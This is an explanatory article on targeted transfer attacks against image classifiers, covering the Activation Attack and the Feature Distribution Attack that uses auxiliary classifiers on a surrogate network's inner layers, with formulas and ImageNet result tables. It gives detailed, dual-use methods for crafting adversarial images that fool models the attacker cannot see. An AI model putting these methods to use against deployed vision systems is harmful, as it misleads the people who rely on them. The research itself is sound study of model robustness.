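# Targeted transfer attacks that match class-conditional feature distributions in a surrogate network's layers

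## Background: targeted attacks that transfer between image classifiers

A feature distribution attack alters a photograph so that an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, gives it a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The attacker works out the alteration on a network they have, then tries it on another network whose internals they cannot see. Most older attacks of this kind use the first network's final class scores to work out the alteration, whereas a feature distribution attack mainly uses the outputs of that network's inner layers, with the help of small auxiliary classifiers that take those outputs as input.

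Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Experiments in that paper showed that a change too small for a person to notice could change a network's prediction to almost any class. In the illustration from *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the picture still looks like the same panda, but the classifier names some other animal. The 2013 experiments also showed that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed both findings to networks behaving too much like linear functions, in which many tiny pixel changes add up. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial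 Attacks and Defences Competition*, count resistance to such images as part of AI safety, because attackers could use similar weaknesses to take control of far more powerful systems.

### The surrogate and the victim

A transfer attack involves two networks, a surrogate and a victim. The attacker knows the surrogate's weights, so for any image they can compute a gradient, which measures how much some output would rise or fall with a small change to each pixel. The victim is a separately trained network, usually of a different design, and the attacker has neither its weights nor its gradients. They finish altering the image using the surrogate before submitting it to the victim. Many papers call the surrogate the "whitebox" or "source model" and the victim the "blackbox" or "target model".

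Kurakin and colleagues distinguish attackers who can query the victim network while building the image from those who cannot. Experiments on feature distribution attacks mostly concern the second kind, who still know a lot about the victim. In the standard setting, which Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues describe in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same dataset and choose among the same labels. That dataset is usually ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

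### Any wrong label, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a target class beforehand and succeeds only if the model predicts that class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack can succeed with only one.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how much less often targeted attacks transfer than untargeted ones. They took 100 ImageNet pictures that five networks all classified correctly, altered them using one network at a time as the surrogate, and tested the results on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted images fooled the second network, depending on the pair. The second network assigned the target class to between 0% and 4%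 of the targeted images, although the surrogate had assigned it to all of them.

Their maps of the networks' decisions suggest a reason. They varied one photograph along the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and along a random perpendicular direction, and recorded each network's label at every point in that plane. The region with the correct label had much the same border in all five networks, so a change that crossed the border in one tended to cross it in the others. Farther out, the labels differed from network to network. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the plane, so most target classes did not appear there. The maps cover only one photograph and one plane in a space with a huge number of dimensions, but they fit the success rates.

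Untargeted attacks also did better than targeted ones in a 2017 Google Brain contest with many more entrants. Kurakin and colleagues report that the best untargeted attack scored 0.78 out of 1 against the submitted defenses and the best targeted attack 0.40. Targeted attacks probably transfer less well than the 0.40 suggests, because the winning team had seen no transfer of its targeted images and so aimed its entry at several commonly used networks, presumably hoping that defenders had built on them.

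### The pixel budget and the success measures

An attacker with no limits could paint the target object into the picture, so experimenters cap the change. They usually cap the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single color value in the image. For targeted attacks the common budget is ε = 16/255. On the ordinary scale from 0 to 255, this lets a value of 120 end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and every value in the image may change by that much at once. Liu and colleagues instead measured the root mean square change, which averaged about 23 on the same scale for their single-surrogate images. Under a budget of 16, the root mean square change cannot exceed 16, so their 0% to 4% results came from larger changes than the later standard allows.

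Two numbers describe the outcome on the victim:

- The error rate is the share of attacked images that the victim misclassifies in any way.
- The targeted success rate is the share that the victim assigns to the target class.

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measures error rate and targeted success rate only on images that both the surrogate and the victim classify correctly before the attack. Without this restriction, the victim's ordinary mistakes would be attributed to the attack. Every targeted success also counts as an error.

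Other papers use a different denominator. The fooling rate in Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, is calculated only over altered images that fool the surrogate. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 400 of them reach the target class on the surrogate, and 100 of those 400 (and no others) reach it on the victim. The fooling rate is 25% (100 of 400), and the targeted success rate is 10% (100 of 1,000).

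### Computing the change

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a targeted attack it is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability:

J = −log p(target)

With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the third class is the target, J is about 3.17. Raising the target's logit from 0 to 4 increases its probability to 0.71 and reduces J to 0.35. The attacker therefore looks for pixel changes that make J small.

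Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a single step that uses only the sign of the gradient, so that each color value moves up or down by the whole budget. Many smaller steps fool the surrogate more reliably but can transfer worse. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) showed this with untargeted attacks from Google's Inception v3 network to its successor, Inception v4. The single step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and the victim on 28.2%, while ten small steps fooled the surrogate every time but the victim on only 22.8%. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the steps fit the image to peculiarities of the surrogate's decision regions that the victim does not share.

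Their remedy was to add up the gradients from all steps so far and follow the sign of the running total. This raised the victim's error rate to 48.8% and left the surrogate's at 100%. It also won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, though the targeted entry there used a modified step. In the targeted form, each step of the momentum iterative sign method makes two updates:

m ← μ·m + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

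x ← clip(x − α·sign(m), 0, 1)

Here x is the image, with color values scaled from 0 to 1, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to those values. Dividing by ‖∇J‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The running total m starts at zero, and the decay factor μ is normally 1, so old gradients keep their full weight. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, for example 1.6/255 for ten steps within a budget of 16/255. The steps together cannot exceed the budget, so clipping only keeps color values valid. An untargeted attacker uses the loss for the true class and replaces the minus sign with a plus.

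The table follows three color values, on the 0–255 scale, through the second step. The gradients are invented.

| | Value A | Value B | Value C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Running total m after step 1 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Image after step 1 | 118.4 | 65.6 | 198.4 |
| New gradient | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| New gradient divided by 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
| Running total m after step 2 | 0.85 | −0.175 | −0.525 |
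| Image after step 2 | 116.8 | 67.2 | 200.0 |

Value B shows the effect of momentum. The new gradient on its own would move B back down to 64, but the total is still negative, so B keeps rising. For value C, the new gradient is strong enough to reverse the direction.

### How far the output loss gets

In 2020 this method, with cross-entropy as its loss, was a standard baseline for targeted transfer. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues ran it for ten steps with perturbations limited to 16/255. For each pair of networks, they attacked 15,000 images with five random target classes per image, for a total of 75,000 attacks.

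| Surrogate | Victim | Error rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 48.7% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 41.4% | 3.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 46.2% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 49.6% | 1.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 | 44.6% | 5.5% |

The victim, DenseNet-121, misclassifies nearly half the images but assigns only 3% to the attacker's target class. That is still well above the roughly 0.04% expected if its errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, so a little information about the target class does transfer. The short run also lowers these numbers, since targeted attacks converge slowly.

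The known way to improve targeted transfer was to use more surrogates. Liu and colleagues computed each adversarial image on four networks at once, and a fifth network assigned 11% to 46% of the images to the target class, though the changes to the images were larger than before. Dong and colleagues used six surrogates and a perturbation budget of 48/255, three times the usual one. Their targeted success rate was 11% to 18% on ordinary victim networks and below 1% on those trained on adversarial examples.

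Feature-based attacks use a single surrogate and guide the attack with its inner layers instead of its final scores. They assume that the final scores depend too much on the particular network, and that some inner layer represents the classes in a way that other networks share.

### Feature maps and layer names

The networks in these experiments are convolutional, and three of them recur throughout. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. A layer's channels together form its feature map for a given image. A layer's depth is its position between the image and the logits. Deeper layers have coarser grids and more channels.

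*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet-50. Each of the network's 16 blocks computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. The blocks are in four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3, with feature maps of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 respectively. In group 3, the feature map has 1,024 channels, or about 200,000 numbers per image.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) introduced DenseNet-121 in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. Each layer appends 32 new channels to everything the earlier layers in the same block have produced, rather than adding its output to its input. The four blocks have 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers, and transition layers between them halve the channel count and the grid's height and width. By the end of block 3, the feature map has 1,024 channels on a 14×14 grid, the same shape as in ResNet-50's group 3.

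VGG-19 is the oldest and simplest of the three. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built networks of 16 to 19 weight layers from 3×3 filters. VGG-19 has 16 convolutions in a row, followed by three fully connected layers. The last eight convolutions have 512 filters each, and the attacks in the 2020 experiments target only those convolutions and the layers after them.

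The 2020 papers identify a layer by a code that counts through the network. For ResNet-50, "3,4,5" means block 5 of group 3, counted after all 3 blocks of group 1 and all 4 of group 2. Group 3 is called "layer3" in PyTorch's code library and "conv4_x" in the original ResNet paper. For VGG-19, the papers number only the attacked layers, starting from 0, so their layer 5 is the sixth 512-filter convolution.

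| Code | Plain name | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 3,1 | ResNet-50, group 2, block 1 | 28×28 |
| 3,4,5 | ResNet-50, group 3, block 5 | 14×14 |
| 3,4,6,3 | ResNet-50, group 4, block 3 | 7×7 |
| 6,2 | DenseNet-121, block 2, layer 2 | 28×28 |
| 6,12,24 | DenseNet-121, block 3, layer 24 | 14×14 |
| 6,12,24,16 | DenseNet-121, block 4, layer 16 | 7×7 |
| 5 | VGG-19, 512-filter convolution 6 | 14×14 |

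## The Activation Attack of 2019: copying the features of one target image

The feature distribution attack developed from a simpler method, the Activation Attack, which Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*. To make a classifier label a dog as a plane, the attacker picks a real photograph from the target class (plane) and changes the pixels of the source image (the dog) until one layer of the surrogate produces a similar feature map for both.

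Two earlier groups had copied features in this way. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, changed images to give them the features of unrelated "guide" pictures. The network used to compute the changes assigned 95% of these images to the guide's class. Other networks misclassified 54% on average, but usually not as the guide's class. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, used a version that needed less computation to impersonate people in face recognition systems, with full access to the network. The Activation Attack applies the same idea to transfer attacks.

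### How the attack works

The loss is the Euclidean distance between two feature maps at a chosen layer L:

J = ‖f_L(target image) − f_L(attacked image)‖₂

Here f_L(x) is the list of all the numbers in layer L's feature map for image x. To get the distance, the attacker subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. The gradient runs from layer L back to the pixels, so the layers after L and the class scores play no part. The attacker builds the image in four steps:

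1. Draw a target class at random.
2. Compute the layer L feature maps of the source image and of every image in a small library for that class (100 images per class for CIFAR-10, 20 for ImageNet).
3. Take the library image whose feature map is furthest from the source image's as the target image.
4. Run ten steps of the momentum iterative sign method, with J in place of cross-entropy.

The loss doesn't refer to any class, so the attack depends on three assumptions, which Inkawhich and colleagues spell out. First, pixel changes within the budget must be able to move the features far enough to change the surrogate's label. Second, the two networks must have learned similar features, so that changing a feature in the surrogate also changes its counterpart in the victim. Research on transfer learning had made this plausible, at least for networks trained on similar data. Third, the classes must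 lie in similar directions from one another in both feature spaces. If the direction from dog to plane differs between the networks, the victim may well misclassify the dog image, but probably not as a plane.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Inkawhich and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and attacked its 10,000 test images. Each network had a test error below 7%. For ImageNet, they used two pretrained networks and 15,000 images. Their largest perturbation budget was 0.07 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 18/255, slightly above the usual 16/255.

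The table shows the results at that budget with ResNet-50 as the victim. The momentum method with cross-entropy was the best of three baselines in every case, and the Activation Attack rows show results for that attack's best layer. The last column is the targeted success rate divided by the error rate.

| Dataset and surrogate | Attack | Error rate | Targeted success rate | Share of errors in the target class |
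|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Momentum method | 84.1% | 42.5% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | 91.5% | 75.1% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Momentum method | 76.2% | 37.7% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Activation Attack | 80.8% | 55.6% | 69% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Momentum method | 47.8% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | 80.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

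On CIFAR-10, the Activation Attack caused more errors than the momentum method, and a larger share of those errors fell in the target class. The comparison slightly favors the Activation Attack because its layer was chosen by comparing layers on the same test results, while the momentum method had no layer to choose. That advantage is unlikely to explain leads of 33 and 18 percentage points.

On ImageNet the attack caused far more errors than the momentum method but hardly any more targeted successes. Its lead in targeted success was 0.3 points, or at most about 50 images out of 15,000, and the layer was again chosen after a sweep. The lead disappeared when Gao, Cheng and colleagues compared the two attacks in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), using 5,000 ImageNet images, with the same budget and twenty steps for each attack. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the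 Activation Attack reached the target class on 1.8% of images and the momentum method on 2.4%. The Activation Attack also did worse in the other eleven pairs of networks.

Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the poor ImageNet result to the networks, which both misclassify about a quarter of ordinary test images. They argue that less accurate networks have less similar decision boundaries. The high error rate under attack fits this account, because the attack pushes images out of the correct class in both networks but toward different wrong classes.

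Differences between the surrogate and victim networks can only be part of the explanation, because the attack usually failed on the ImageNet surrogate itself. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues report in the paper's *Supplemental Material* (2019) that this surrogate assigned only 20.1% of the Activation Attack's images to the target class. The figure was above 99% for both CIFAR-10 surrogates, and the momentum method reached 99.99% on the ImageNet surrogate.

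Of the images that reached the target class on the surrogate, 8.6% also reached it on the victim, nearly four times the momentum method's rate. Copied features may transfer better once the copy is good enough, or these images may have been easier, for example because their target class resembled the true one.

### Which layers transferred best

Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the attack at layers throughout each network. On CIFAR-10, attacks using DenseNet-121 transferred best from the end of block 4, the last feature map before the classifier, and most of block 4 worked well. Attacks using VGG-19 transferred best from its middle layers, and the best of these was the first 512-filter convolution, the ninth of 16. On ImageNet, early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 worked better than deep ones, and the end of block 2 was arguably the best. The best depth therefore depended on both the training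 data and the architecture.

The curve of success against layer depth depended much less on the victim. On CIFAR-10, each surrogate was used to attack two victims, and the curve kept its shape when the victim changed. An attacker can therefore test each layer against a second network of their own, then attack the real victim from the layer that did best.

The 2019 ImageNet test had only one victim, but Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern on ImageNet with three victims per surrogate. Their results differ from the 2019 ones on DenseNet-121, where their attacks transferred better from deeper layers. One possible reason is that the 2019 targeted success rates were so close to zero that the ranking of layers depended mostly on the error rate. A less likely reason is that Gao and colleagues' sweep used an easier target, the class with the second-highest score for the clean image, because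 the trend for their own attacks stayed the same with harder targets.

### Two attempts to explain the layers

A full sweep is slow, so Inkawhich and colleagues looked for signs of a good layer that an attacker could measure without a victim model. They first measured class separation, comparing the average angle between the feature maps of two images from the same class with the average angle for two images from different classes. When a layer separates the classes well, the first angle is small and the second is large. The classes separated late in the CIFAR-10 DenseNet-121 and earlier in VGG-19, which agrees with the sweeps. But attacks on the layer with the largest gap between the two angles did not always transfer best.

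They also measured how far the attack moved each image from its original, first by ordinary pixel distance and then by movement along only the first two principal components, the two directions in which the clean images vary most. Speckled noise can add up to a large pixel distance but hardly move an image in those directions. They expected good layers to produce images further from the originals, since such images are more likely to have crossed a decision boundary.

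On CIFAR-10, this held for the principal components but was roughly reversed for pixels. Attacks from block 4 of DenseNet-121 moved images further along the components but less in pixel distance, and the best VGG-19 layer behaved much the same way. However, the best DenseNet-121 layer did not produce the largest movement. On ImageNet, the largest movement came from layers in block 3, while the best transfer came from the end of block 2. Inkawhich and colleagues count the ImageNet result as support because movement and transfer both peak at earlier layers than on CIFAR-10, but they call none of their findings "absolutely conclusive".

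In the supplement, Inkawhich and colleagues used the two analyses to choose layers in advance on SVHN, a ten-class dataset of photographed house-number digits. The most informative case is MobileNetV2, a surrogate they had not swept before. The analyses pointed to layers 13 and 14, which performed almost identically against ResNet-50. From layer 13, the Activation Attack beat the momentum method's targeted success rate by 14 to 16 percentage points on all five victims. But they did not attack from any layer that the analyses had ruled out, so the gain may come from the Activation Attack in general, with the choice of layer adding little.

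### One image as a stand-in for a class

The separation analysis suggests one reason why the attack misses its target class on ImageNet. No layer of the ImageNet DenseNet-121 separated the classes well, so the region around one goldfish picture's feature map may belong largely to other classes. Ten steps within the budget also bring the features only part of the way to those of the target image. That was usually enough on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with clear gaps between them, but on ImageNet the features can end up in any of 999 other classes. The ImageNet feature maps are also larger. The one at the end of block 2 has about 400,000 numbers, all of which the attack is meant to match at once.

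Gao and colleagues object to the distance itself because it compares feature maps position by position. Suppose one channel responds to floppy ears and its grid has only four positions. A dog on the left might produce the values 5, 0, 0, 0, and the same dog on the right 0, 0, 0, 5. The distance between them is √50, or about 7.1, although the channel responds equally strongly to both. A picture with no ears, which produces 0, 0, 0, 0, is only 5 away from either.

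Choosing the furthest library image therefore favors pictures with the object in a different place, and the attack uses part of its pixel budget to move features around the grid. Gao and colleagues also tried matching only each channel's mean and variance, which are the same for both dogs. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and still a single target image, this raised the targeted success rate on ResNet-50 from 1.8% to 4.2%. At least some of the Activation Attack's weakness thus came from how it compared images, not from having only one to copy.

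Inkawhich and colleagues suggest aiming instead at the centroid of the target class, the average feature map of many examples, which depends less on the peculiarities of one photograph. Rozsa and colleagues had already used such targets for faces. They averaged the features of up to 50 pictures per person, and their attacks reached at least 98% of about 2,600 identities, though only on the network they had access to.

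Their features came from a fully connected layer, which has no grid. In a convolutional layer, averaging can blur positions together. For example, the average of the two dogs above is 2.5, 0, 0, 2.5, which matches neither dog. Inkawhich and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to move feature maps along the directions between class averages, which worked poorly on convolutional networks. In 2020, they replaced the target image with a small classifier trained to recognize the whole class from its features at a given layer.

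## The Feature Distribution Attack: one small classifier per class and layer

*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich et al., 2020) introduced the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), the classifier-based successor to the Activation Attack. The classifier takes the surrogate's feature map at one layer and estimates the probability that the map comes from the target class. The attacker trains it on all the training photographs of that class, about 1,300 in ImageNet, and on photographs of the other 999 classes, then changes the source image's pixels to raise the probability. The Feature Disruptive Attack, a different method, is also abbreviated FDA.

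### Training an auxiliary classifier

The attacker starts with a trained surrogate, its training images, a layer and a target class. Suppose the layer is block 5 of group 3 in ResNet-50 and the target class is "goose". The preparation has four steps:

1. Freeze the surrogate's weights and remove everything after the chosen block.
2. Run batches of ImageNet training images through the remaining layers and collect their feature maps.
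3. Label the feature maps of goose photographs 1 and all others 0.
4. Train the auxiliary classifier to predict these labels.

This is a one-versus-all classifier, because it separates one class from all the rest together. Every combination of layer and class needs its own classifier, with its own weights. The architecture is always the same: two hidden layers of 200 units each, followed by a single output unit. The output is a logit z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability:

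p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12.

Only about one ImageNet training image in 1,000 shows a goose, so a classifier that always outputs "not a goose" would be right 99.9% of the time. Inkawhich and colleagues describe their training batches as "unbiased", which could mean that they kept this proportion or corrected for it. In their follow-up paper, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, they sampled equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

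The auxiliary classifiers have few layers but a great many weights, because the first hidden layer connects every number in the feature map to each of its 200 units. For ResNet-50's group 3, block 5, the count is:

| Connection | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map to first hidden layer | 1,024 × 14 × 14 × 200 | 40,140,800 |
| First to second hidden layer | 200 × 200 | 40,000 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 200 × 1 | 200 |

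A classifier for this layer has about 40 million weights, nearly all of them in the first connection, while all of ResNet-50 has about 26 million. Stored as 32-bit numbers, one classifier takes about 160 megabytes, and a set for all 1,000 classes takes about 160 gigabytes. The convolutional classifiers in the follow-up paper need only about 1.3 million weights for the same layer. Classifiers for group 2 are twice as large as those for this layer because the feature maps there have twice as many numbers.

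Because of this preparation, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) class FDA as "resource-intensive" in *Everywhere Attack*, along with attacks that train an image generator for each target class. They contrast both with simple-gradient attacks, which need only the surrogate and the image. However, the attacker has to train the goose classifier only once and can then use it on any number of source images.

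### Running the attack

The attacker attaches the goose classifier to the truncated surrogate, forming one network that maps pixels to p. The attacker can then compute the gradient of p with respect to the image by backpropagating through the classifier and the surrogate's early layers. Like the Activation Attack, this doesn't use the surrogate's later layers or class scores.

The loss is binary cross-entropy with 1 as the correct answer:

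J = −log p

Ten steps of the momentum iterative sign method then reduce J within the usual budget of 16/255.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested three objectives. Below, x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image and f_L is the feature map at layer L. The auxiliary classifiers for the target and source classes give the probabilities p_target and p_source.

| Version | Name in the paper | Quantity to maximize |
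|---|---|---|
| Plain | FDA | p_target(x′) |
| With source minimization | FDA+ms | 0.8 · p_target(x′) − 0.2 · p_source(x′) |
| With the feature-distance term | FDA+fd | p_target(x′) + 10⁻⁶ · ‖f_L(x′) − f_L(x)‖₂ / ‖f_L(x)‖₂ |

Source minimization penalizes features that still resemble the original class. Making a network classify a bulldog as a goose this way takes two auxiliary classifiers, one for each class. The feature-distance term, which needs no second classifier, measures how far the features have moved from those of the clean image, as a fraction of the clean feature map's length. A fraction of 0.5 adds 0.0000005 to the objective.

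Inkawhich and colleagues chose the weights 0.8 and 10⁻⁶ by experiment. They expected both additions to help because both push the image to move far from its starting point. The formulas contain probabilities, but the attack minimizes binary cross-entropy plus any extra term. This difference matters when explaining why such a small weight has any effect.

### What the classifier measures

Each auxiliary classifier estimates the probability of the target class given the features. It does not model the density of that class's features, which would be high for common feature maps and low for rare ones, although the attack's name suggests that it does. The classifier is also separate from the surrogate's own softmax output, though a NeurIPS reviewer of the follow-up paper, which the conference published, warned that the notation p(y | f_L(x)) makes the two easy to confuse.

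Bayes' theorem shows how the classifier's output relates to densities. Let h be a feature map, and let π be the share of training examples that come from the target class. Then:

p = π · P(h | target) / [π · P(h | target) + (1 − π) · P(h | other)]

Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives the logit:

z = log [P(h | target) / P(h | other)] + log [π / (1 − π)]

The second term is a constant, equal to 0 if the training batches contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples and about −6.9 if one example in 1,000 is positive. The logit of an ideal classifier is therefore the logarithm of a density ratio plus a constant. Statisticians use this identity both to build classifiers from density ratios and to estimate density ratios from classifiers. For example, *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) estimates density ratios by fitting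 a logistic regression and subtracting the constant from its logit.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the ratio of two densities does not determine the densities themselves. A ratio of 1,000 could come from densities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, or from 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵³. In the second case, the feature map is very unusual for a goose and even more unusual for anything else.

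To see how an attack can end up there, suppose a single feature h follows a bell curve centered on 2 for geese and on 0 for all other images, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are equally common. The ideal logit is then 2h − 2.

| Feature value h | Logit | Probability of goose | Goose density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
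| 4 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.99999998 | 0.00000000000001 |

The most typical goose has a feature value of 2, but the goose logit keeps rising past that point. An attack that raises the logit moves the feature to 4 and beyond, where real geese are rare. Maximizing the goose probability produces features that distinguish geese from other images, but these features may not be typical of geese.

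Neural networks can behave like this far beyond their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It proves that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem does not determine which class gains the confidence, and it requires inputs without an upper limit, while the pixel budget restricts how far an attack can move the features. Still, it means that a high probability from such a classifier is weak evidence that the features are typical.

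Large logits are probably poor estimates of the true ratio too. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that when two distributions lie far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio badly. The problem appeared once the average log ratio over samples from the first distribution exceeded about 20 (a ratio of roughly half a billion). In a one-dimensional example, 10,000 samples were not enough for a good estimate, and each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the sample size. An auxiliary classifier has about 1,300 positive examples and 200,000 inputs. Inkawhich and colleagues did not measure how far apart their distributions were, but Rhodes and colleagues note that average log ratios in the hundreds easily occur in high dimensions.

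A ratio still has advantages over a density for an attack. It is easier to estimate, since 1,300 photographs would be far too few to estimate the density of 200,000 features. It also depends only on what separates the target class from the others. If grass is as common behind geese as behind other objects, matching it does not raise the logit. The Activation Attack uses part of its pixel budget to copy the background of its target photograph. Training on many photographs also helps with the position problem that Gao and colleagues identified, because the classifier can learn that the same response is evidence of a goose at several places in the grid.

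The attack needs only a gradient that moves the features in a useful direction, not accurate probabilities. But a high target-class probability at one layer doesn't guarantee the target label. In the follow-up paper, Inkawhich and colleagues report that the surrogate often still assigned attacked images to another class even when their intermediate features had a target-class probability of nearly 100%.

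### The ten-class test

Training classifiers for 1,000 classes at every layer would have taken a great deal of computation, so Inkawhich and colleagues ran most of their tests with ten randomly chosen classes: grey owl, goose, bulldog, hippo, cannon, fire truck, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign. They trained classifiers at 14 layers of DenseNet-121, 14 layers of ResNet-50 and ten layers of VGG-19, 380 in total.

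The test images were ImageNet validation photographs of the same ten classes. The attack targeted each of the other nine classes in turn for every photograph that both networks classified correctly. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so there were at most 4,500 attacks for each pair of networks and each layer. The victim network's output still covered all 1,000 labels, so a random error was no more likely to land on the target class than in a full ImageNet test.

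The table shows results for FDA with the feature-distance term, using the best layer of each surrogate. Each lead is FDA's margin over the best of three baselines: the Activation Attack, the momentum method with cross-entropy, and projected gradient descent, a similar output-loss attack that starts from a random point within the budget.

| Surrogate | Targeted success rate, average of two victims | Victim for the comparison | Lead in targeted success | Lead in error rate |
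|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 34% | ResNet-50 | 32 points | 14 points |
| ResNet-50 | 18% | DenseNet-121 | 17 points | 27 points |
| VGG-19 | 2.3% | ResNet-50 | 2 points | 15 points |

Across the layers, FDA with the feature-distance term generally had the highest targeted success rate, followed by FDA with source minimization and then plain FDA. All three were well ahead of the baselines. The feature-distance version caused the most errors from early layers, and the source-minimization version caused the most from later ones. Plain FDA often caused fewer errors than the Activation Attack but had a much higher targeted success rate, as one would expect if the classifier describes the class better than a single photograph does.

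VGG-19 was a poor surrogate, but as a victim it was nearly as easy to attack as ResNet-50. Zeng and colleagues found a similar weakness in VGG-16 as a surrogate for attacks on the output, so the problem is not specific to FDA. They ran 200 steps instead of ten, varied the image at each step to reduce overfitting, and maximized the raw target score. Averaged over four victims, their attack reached the target class on 38.6% of images made with ResNet-50, 24.2% with DenseNet-121 and 7.7% with VGG-16. The victims differed slightly between surrogates, but not enough to explain these gaps.

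### All 1,000 classes

The ten-class results may not hold for the other 990 classes, and Inkawhich and colleagues picked the best layer using the same results they then reported. They addressed both problems by training classifiers for all 1,000 classes at the layers that had done best, the end of block 3 in DenseNet-121 and block 5 of group 3 in ResNet-50. Each source image now had a random target class. They left out VGG-19 as a surrogate because of its poor results.

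Each cell gives the error rate, then the targeted success rate, in percent.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 21.4 / 0.6 | 23.1 / 0.3 | 20.2 / 0.5 | 22.4 / 0.3 |
| Momentum method | 45.5 / 2.2 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 46.7 / 1.3 |
| Plain FDA | 64.3 / 18.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 54.6 / 6.9 |
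| FDA with source minimization | 91.9 / 23.4 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 |
| FDA with the feature-distance term | 81.7 / 30.9 | 81.2 / 29.0 | 82.6 / 24.3 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

These are averages over four random sets of 10,000 images, with a standard deviation below 1%, so chance cannot explain the differences. The layers that worked for ten classes also worked for the rest, since the targeted success rates are close to those from the ten-class test. The average over the two victims fell from 34% to 30% for DenseNet-121 and rose from 18% to 20% for ResNet-50.

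In transfers from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, plain FDA reached the target class about eight times as often as the momentum method. Most of that gain came because a larger share of the misclassified images landed in the target class, 28% under plain FDA compared with about 5% under the momentum method.

Adding source minimization raised the error rate by almost 28 points but targeted success by only about 5, so the share of errors in the target class fell slightly, to 25%. Adding the feature-distance term raised the error rate by 17 points and targeted success by nearly 13, so that share rose to 38%. The other three pairs of networks show the same pattern.

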